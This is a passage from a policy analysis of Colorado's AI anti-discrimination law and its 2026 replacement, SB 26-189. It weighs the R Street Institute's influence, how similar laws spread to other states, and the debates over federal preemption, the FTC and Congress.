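The legislature passed Rodriguez's replacement bill, SB 26-189, in less than two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 1 May, passed the Senate 34 to 1 on 7 May, and passed the House 57 to 6 on 9 May. The Senate accepted the House's amendments on 12 May, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

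R Street objected most to duties that applied before any harm occurred, and most of those are gone. The 60-person Denver employer no longer has a special duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, and it no longer has to run a risk management program, write a yearly impact assessment or report discrimination to the attorney general. Its vendor must still document the software's intended uses, training data and known limitations, but does not have to explain how it tested for discrimination or reduced it. R Street's doubts about whether engineers can remove bias matter less now because the new law does not require anyone to try to remove it.

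The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) kept most of the rights of individuals. The employer must tell applicants that it uses such software, though a prominent link or posting is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and explain how to ask for more information. The rejected applicant can correct inaccurate personal data, but not scores or predictions. She can also ask for review by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the decision and "does not default to the system output".

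The 52-year-old applicant whom the software marked down for an old graduation date would therefore learn that the software had played a part. She would have less chance of learning why, because the employer no longer has to give the main reasons for its decision. There would also be no impact assessment for the attorney general to demand. The new law addresses the secrecy that Consumer Reports complained about, but it does little to uncover bias that no single applicant can see. It also mostly wouldn't reach the hospital algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs, since a Colorado hospital covered by federal health privacy law has to give its patients little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

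R Street got only part of what it wanted on vagueness. The new law avoids the argument over what counts as AI by regulating "automated decision-making technology", meaning any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used in a decision about a person. This is clearer, but it could cover a simple scoring formula that few people would call AI. The law also replaces "substantial factor" with "materially influence", which requires the output to be more than a minimal factor and to affect the outcome. Companies will probably argue about the meaning of that term too. The law requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase it does not define.

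Small employers gained less than large ones because the small-deployer exemption, now gone, had already spared them the heaviest paperwork. A 40-person firm no longer has a duty of care or a reporting duty, but it still has to handle notices, corrections and reviews. Small developers have less to document but still have no exemption, although Weiser suggested one. Makers of general-purpose chatbots did better because the law excludes their products if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and the terms of use forbid such use.

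The new law comes closest to R Street's position in relying on existing discrimination law, though it also makes that law easier to use against software vendors. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes and divides liability between them according to fault. A developer is liable only if the customer used the software as intended. The law also voids contract terms that shift the cost of one company's discrimination onto the other, so a vendor cannot require an employer to cover the vendor's damages for a biased product.

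Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must give companies 60 days to fix any violation he thinks can be fixed, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This grace period resembles the safe harbors in the August letter.

*Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (The Colorado Sun, 2026) quotes Rodriguez as saying that "everybody lost and everybody won". A coalition of labor and consumer groups called the bill a good first step. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for it but said it did "nowhere near enough", and wanted consumers to be able to sue under it.

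### The unfinished rules

By 1 January 2027, Weiser must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review. His office published a revised draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. EPIC, which had defended the original Act, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. An EPIC lawyer also testified.

Business groups wanted weaker rules and more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the draft went beyond the statute, including in its presumption about when software materially influences a decision. He asked that the rules not bind anyone until twelve months after publication. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies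 adjusted. Crenshaw complained that the office had published no figures on what compliance would cost. This criticism is fair and applies to both sides of the debate.

The xAI case was still pending in October, and enforcement was suspended, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). If the April order stays in place, SB 26-189 will take effect in January, but nobody will be able to enforce its new duties until the court rules. Companies may therefore get much of the extra time they asked for, though they cannot know how much.

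### How much influence R Street had

The final law resembles what R Street wanted, but people in stronger positions had asked for the same things earlier. Polis set out his objections in his signing letter before R Street published its first commentary, which quoted the letter. Weiser suggested replacing deployers' impact assessments with disclosure three months before the August letter. R Street's article reports that by May 2025 Polis and some lawmakers had recommended a start date of January 2027, which SB 26-189 adopted. The only bill with the August letter's start date, August 2027, died without reaching the floor.

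Polis probably had the most influence. He put the Act on the special session's agenda and convened the group that designed its replacement. Colorado's business groups stopped bills they disliked in May and August 2025, and the Colorado Technology Association was central to the final negotiations. The business groups did not get everything they wanted, for example in the liability provisions.

Polis released his framework in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), before xAI sued and the Justice Department joined the case. The lawsuit may have made legislators more willing to vote for a replacement, but it could not have shaped the framework's design.

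R Street may have helped indirectly by giving opponents arguments and making Colorado a cautionary example elsewhere. There is little evidence of direct influence beyond Thierer's signature on a letter that another think tank organized.

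## Did Colorado's law spread to other states, and does that justify federal preemption?

No other state enacted Colorado's full model, and Colorado has since dropped it. States have passed a growing number of other AI laws with differing terms, and R Street often presents the spread of Colorado's model and the growth of these other laws as one trend. The growing number of differing laws is a fair argument for federal rules on the most powerful AI models, which companies sell in much the same form everywhere. It is a weaker argument for overriding state rules on hiring or lending software, and the main House proposals of 2026 would leave most such rules in place.

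### Which states copied Colorado

R Street predicted in its first commentary on the Act, in May 2024, that other states would copy it. In March 2026, its *AI Policy Contagion* called bills on algorithmic discrimination contagious and named Texas and South Carolina among the states that had pushed Colorado's model. The article promoted a joint report, the American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten*, which ranks the worst state AI policies and puts Colorado's law first.

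The ranking offers little evidence about whether other states copied Colorado's law, because its other nine entries cover separate subjects, such as a robot tax in New York, a ban on AI mental health care in Nevada and an Arkansas law on who owns AI output. Governors had signed the measures in only six of the ten entries.

Virginia came closest to following Colorado. Its legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025 and called it "burdensome" to the industry, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

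Texas legislators started with a broader bill but passed a law that requires intent to prove discrimination. Hayden (2026) notes in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, that disparate impact alone does not prove a violation of the Texas law. Texas therefore addressed the same subject as Colorado but rejected liability without intent, the feature that Polis had disliked most.

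Connecticut's similar bill failed in 2024, but the state later adopted some of the same ideas. In 2025 it overhauled its privacy law to let people opt out of profiling used in automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it required impact assessments for that profiling. In 2026 it passed a wider AI act, whose discrimination provisions concern employment. Arnold & Porter explain that employers in Connecticut cannot defend themselves by blaming the software, but a court may count bias testing in their favor. The act does not require this testing, whereas Colorado's law would have required employers to check for bias.

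Illinois prohibits employers that use predictive analytics from discriminating, including by using an applicant's zip code as a stand-in for race. Minnesota, like Connecticut, gives people a right to opt out of profiling. Hayden counts 26 laws in 14 states from 2023 to 2025 on high-risk automated decisions or algorithmic discrimination, but many have little to do with Colorado's model. The count includes limits on government use of AI, rules against health insurers denying care solely on a computer's recommendation, and a measure on language services.

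California may have had more influence than Colorado. In 2025, California adopted detailed rules on automated decisions under its privacy law, including a right to opt out. Colorado's replacement law contains similar exemptions and consumer rights.

R Street correctly predicted that legislators in other states would introduce bills like Colorado's, but if it meant that those bills would become law, it was wrong. Opposition from groups like R Street may have helped stop some of them, but in Virginia and Connecticut the governors' objections were decisive.

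### How large is the patchwork?

R Street usually measures the patchwork by counting bills. Thierer told Congress in September 2025 that more than 1,000 were pending, and the March 2026 article put the number above 1,500. *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (Purnell and Thierer, 2026) cites more than 1,800 "AI-related laws" that are "currently pending", meaning bills.

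State legislators introduced 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, Hayden reports, but only 136 became law, and only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies. Hayden found 276 laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 that had some connection to AI. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, regulated the private companies that develop or deploy it. Many of the others funded university programs, set up task forces or outlawed sexual deepfakes.

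These numbers suggest that the patchwork is small but growing quickly. If both counts used the same standard, 26 of the 33 laws on developers and deployers date from 2025. The survey stops before 2026, so it leaves out Connecticut's new act and Colorado's replacement law.

Hayden mainly argues that state laws show a consensus among legislators in both parties, who want people to make the most important decisions, companies to disclose their use of AI, and someone to be liable when it causes harm. But Hayden concedes that the laws do not all share "the same definitions and language", which is most of what R Street complains about. A vendor may agree with all of these principles and still need a lawyer to find out whether its résumé screener "materially influences" a decision in Colorado. Hayden's evidence of shared aims is more useful for writing a federal law than for showing that one is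 unnecessary, and the survey accepts that some narrow preemption could be sensible.

A low count of states with similar laws does not answer R Street's other argument, that one large state is enough. Purnell and Thierer point out that companies generally cannot make 50 versions of the same foundation model or chatbot, so they follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. That is persuasive for rules about how to train or test a model, but much less so for Colorado's law. A vendor can show a notice to applicants in Colorado and not to those in Texas, and employers with staff in several states already deal with different employment laws in each. Complying with 50 sets of definitions would still cost money, but companies would not have to follow Colorado's rules in Texas.

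### Thierer's plan for Congress

Thierer set out R Street's case for preemption in his September 2025 testimony. He began with the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. He argued that state AI rules often affect people far outside the state, and that California and New York should not "be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". Courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce substantially outweighs its local benefits, but Thierer wanted Congress to act without waiting for the courts. He also argued that AI systems become more useful as more people use them, so dividing the market by state would make the products worse.

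He cited federal laws on telecommunications, aviation, railroads and internet taxes as precedents. The last of these, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, according to the R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*, a news report on the hearing. It is a limited precedent for the Colorado dispute because blocking a discrimination law, unlike blocking a tax, may remove a protection as well as a cost.

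Thierer said Congress could either pause state AI laws with a moratorium or override specific kinds of them. For the second option, he proposed three steps:

- **Frontier models.** Congress would override state rules on the companies that build the most advanced models, and on the models themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee them instead. Thierer argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and the classified information that the job requires.
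- **Bias.** Congress would override state requirements for AI audits and algorithmic impact assessments. Any advance rules on discrimination would be federal and would follow existing civil rights standards. States could still punish harmful uses afterwards, under laws that apply to everyone.
- **Definitions.** NIST and the center would run a permanent working group to coordinate whatever Congress left to the states. Thierer's examples of terms that needed a common meaning included "high risk", "substantial factor" and "consequential decision", all of which appeared in the Colorado Act.

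States would also keep control over AI in policing, schools and elections. Congress could write its own "light-touch" rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability rules.

### What would happen to Colorado's law?

Thierer suggested a simple way to divide the work: the federal government would deal with the development of AI and the states with its use. When Representative Darrell Issa asked about this at the hearing, Thierer replied that civil rights and consumer protection laws would be exempt from preemption, as the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* records. Here is how the plan would probably treat the main parts of Colorado's two laws:

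| Provision | Original Act | SB 26-189 | Under Thierer's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Yes | No | Overridden |
| Duty of care and risk program | Yes | No | Probably overridden |
| Vendor's documentation | Yes | Yes, but shorter | Unclear |
| Notice to applicants | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Human review of rejections | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Liability under general discrimination law | Yes | Yes, divided by fault | Mostly kept |

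Thierer named the impact assessment for preemption, which does not fit the division between development and use. In Colorado, the employer had to write the assessment about software it was using, so under that division the state should have kept control of it. Thierer seems to care more about whether a duty applies before or after harm.

That test does not settle whether the 2026 law would be preempted either. The Denver employer must tell applicants about its software before the software has harmed anyone, which counts against the notice requirement. In the requirement's favor, the notice concerns how the software is used and is not an audit or an assessment. Human review comes only after a rejection, but the applicant does not have to show that the rejection was unlawful. Both duties apply only to automated decisions, so neither comes from the kind of general law that Thierer promised to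 leave alone. The vendor's documentation is also hard to classify because it describes how the vendor trained the software but exists to help the employer use it.

If Congress overrode the notice requirement and put nothing in its place, the 52-year-old applicant would keep her right to sue for age discrimination but might never learn that software had scored her. A federal transparency rule could solve this problem. Thierer said Congress could consider such rules but did not make them a condition of preemption.

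### Objections to preemption, and R Street's answers

Defenders of state laws often say that states act because Congress has not, and R Street largely agrees. It accused Congress of procrastinating in a 2024 headline, and in a March 2026 article it expected states to "continue to lead" until Congress stepped in.

The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote in a commentary that the moratorium proposed in 2025 would have replaced all state AI laws, except generally applicable ones, with "essentially nothing". Even supporters of preemption came to see this as a problem. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), the fight over the moratorium produced a consensus that Congress should not preempt state laws without a national framework.

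R Street replies that there would be no legal vacuum, because general consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply. Those laws do little for people like the 52-year-old applicant, who may not know they have a claim. Thierer's federal civil rights standards would also depend partly on agencies that President Trump had told to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement.

Another objection to preemption is that states can correct their mistakes, as Colorado did before any company had to comply. R Street calls this "buyer's remorse" and treats it as evidence that states legislate too hastily. It also cites California, where Governor Gavin Newsom asked legislators to fix an AI transparency law before it took effect. Both cases could equally be evidence that the states' political process works.

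R Street argues that a bad idea can spread before lawmakers fix it, and says California's transparency idea had already reached New York, Florida and Virginia. Thierer also argues that states cannot serve as laboratories if companies must follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Neither argument applies well to Colorado. No other state enacted Colorado's full model during the two years Colorado took to replace it. Although Frazier and Thierer accused legislators in Colorado, California, Illinois and New York of feeling entitled to "impose their will on the rest of the country", employers could have limited Colorado's notices and appeals to Colorado applicants.

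Still, Colorado is an imperfect example of a state correcting its own law. Arnold & Porter point out that negotiators worked under federal pressure, including an executive order and the xAI lawsuit, though Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the Act.

### The moratorium and the executive order

R Street favored a moratorium early on. Thierer published an article calling for a "learning period" on 29 May 2024, twelve days after Polis signed the Act. He then made the case to a House working group in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025). In June 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a ten-year moratorium into the federal budget bill. Thierer also supported a compromise version, and Polis endorsed the general idea.

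The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. A second attempt at preemption, through the annual defense bill, failed that December.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In it, he criticized Colorado's law by name, saying its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. He could not repeal the law by executive order, so he directed federal agencies to pressure states. The Justice Department was to sue over state AI laws, and the Commerce Department was to list "onerous" ones and make states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money.

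In June 2026, Andy Jung of TechFreedom wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation that only the Justice Department had met its deadline of 11 March. The Commerce Department had still not published its list by June. R Street called the order "an important step" but thought the administration could not solve the problem without Congress.

### The Federal Trade Commission's statement

The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to address state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs". The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in July, warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers an AI system away from the objective results they expect, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's.

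Suppose the Denver employer's vendor stops giving extra points for a recent graduation date because it fears liability for age discrimination. Under the commission's theory, this change could be deceptive if customers expected the most accurate scores. The vendor might avoid the problem by telling customers truthfully what the software is designed to do.

That makes the claimed conflict with state law look weak, since the vendor could both avoid discriminating and disclose how it did so. In its announcement, the FTC described Colorado's Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. But the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to comply with both state and federal law. EPIC (2026) told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state laws at all. The commission acknowledged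 that Colorado had replaced its Act but thought the new law posed "many of the same concerns", mainly because of its liability provisions.

R Street agreed with the commission about the patchwork of state laws but opposed its remedy. Purnell and Thierer argued that enforcing the policy would require officials to compare a company's stated ideology with its model's code and outputs, which they believed would violate the First Amendment. They warned that future administrations would use the same power against speech they disliked. This position was consistent with R Street's general suspicion of regulation, but it put the institute at odds with an administration whose broader aims it supported.

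Purnell and Thierer are less careful in their account of Colorado. They endorsed the commission's claim that the state required AI systems to put preferred demographic outcomes ahead of accuracy. The original Act required reasonable care against unlawful discrimination. xAI raised the question of whether that duty would have forced companies to distort their outputs, but no court has answered it. They also did not mention that Colorado had repealed the duty eleven weeks earlier.

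### The bills in Congress

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens". The White House wanted a law by the end of the year, according to Proskauer. Thierer called the framework "a smart starting point" in an interview republished by longform.social.

He was less happy with the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released the same week. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes his criticism in its attack on the bill. The draft would override conflicting state laws but let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. Hayden praised that exception, but from R Street's standpoint it would leave much of the patchwork of state laws in place.

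In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would block state regulation of AI model development for three years, but states could still enforce general laws and regulate how companies deploy and use AI. Most of SB 26-189 would therefore survive, though its documentation requirements for vendors might not. The draft follows Thierer's distinction between development and use more closely than his proposal on bias does. It would also have left in place most of the original Act's duties for employers, including the impact assessments that he wanted Congress to override.

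Issue One's *Concerning New AI Bill Would Harm Our Children and Democracy* argued that the draft would remove state protections without "strong federal protections in their place". The LawAI commentary opposed the draft as written but supported a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes audits, incident reports and risk management rules for large developers, with one national standard for catastrophic risk. The bill would fulfill much of Thierer's first step, on frontier models, but discrimination by hiring software is a different subject. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

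Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft that month. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft might give R Street the preemption it wanted, but only alongside federal powers much stronger than the light-touch rules Thierer had proposed. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of these bills.
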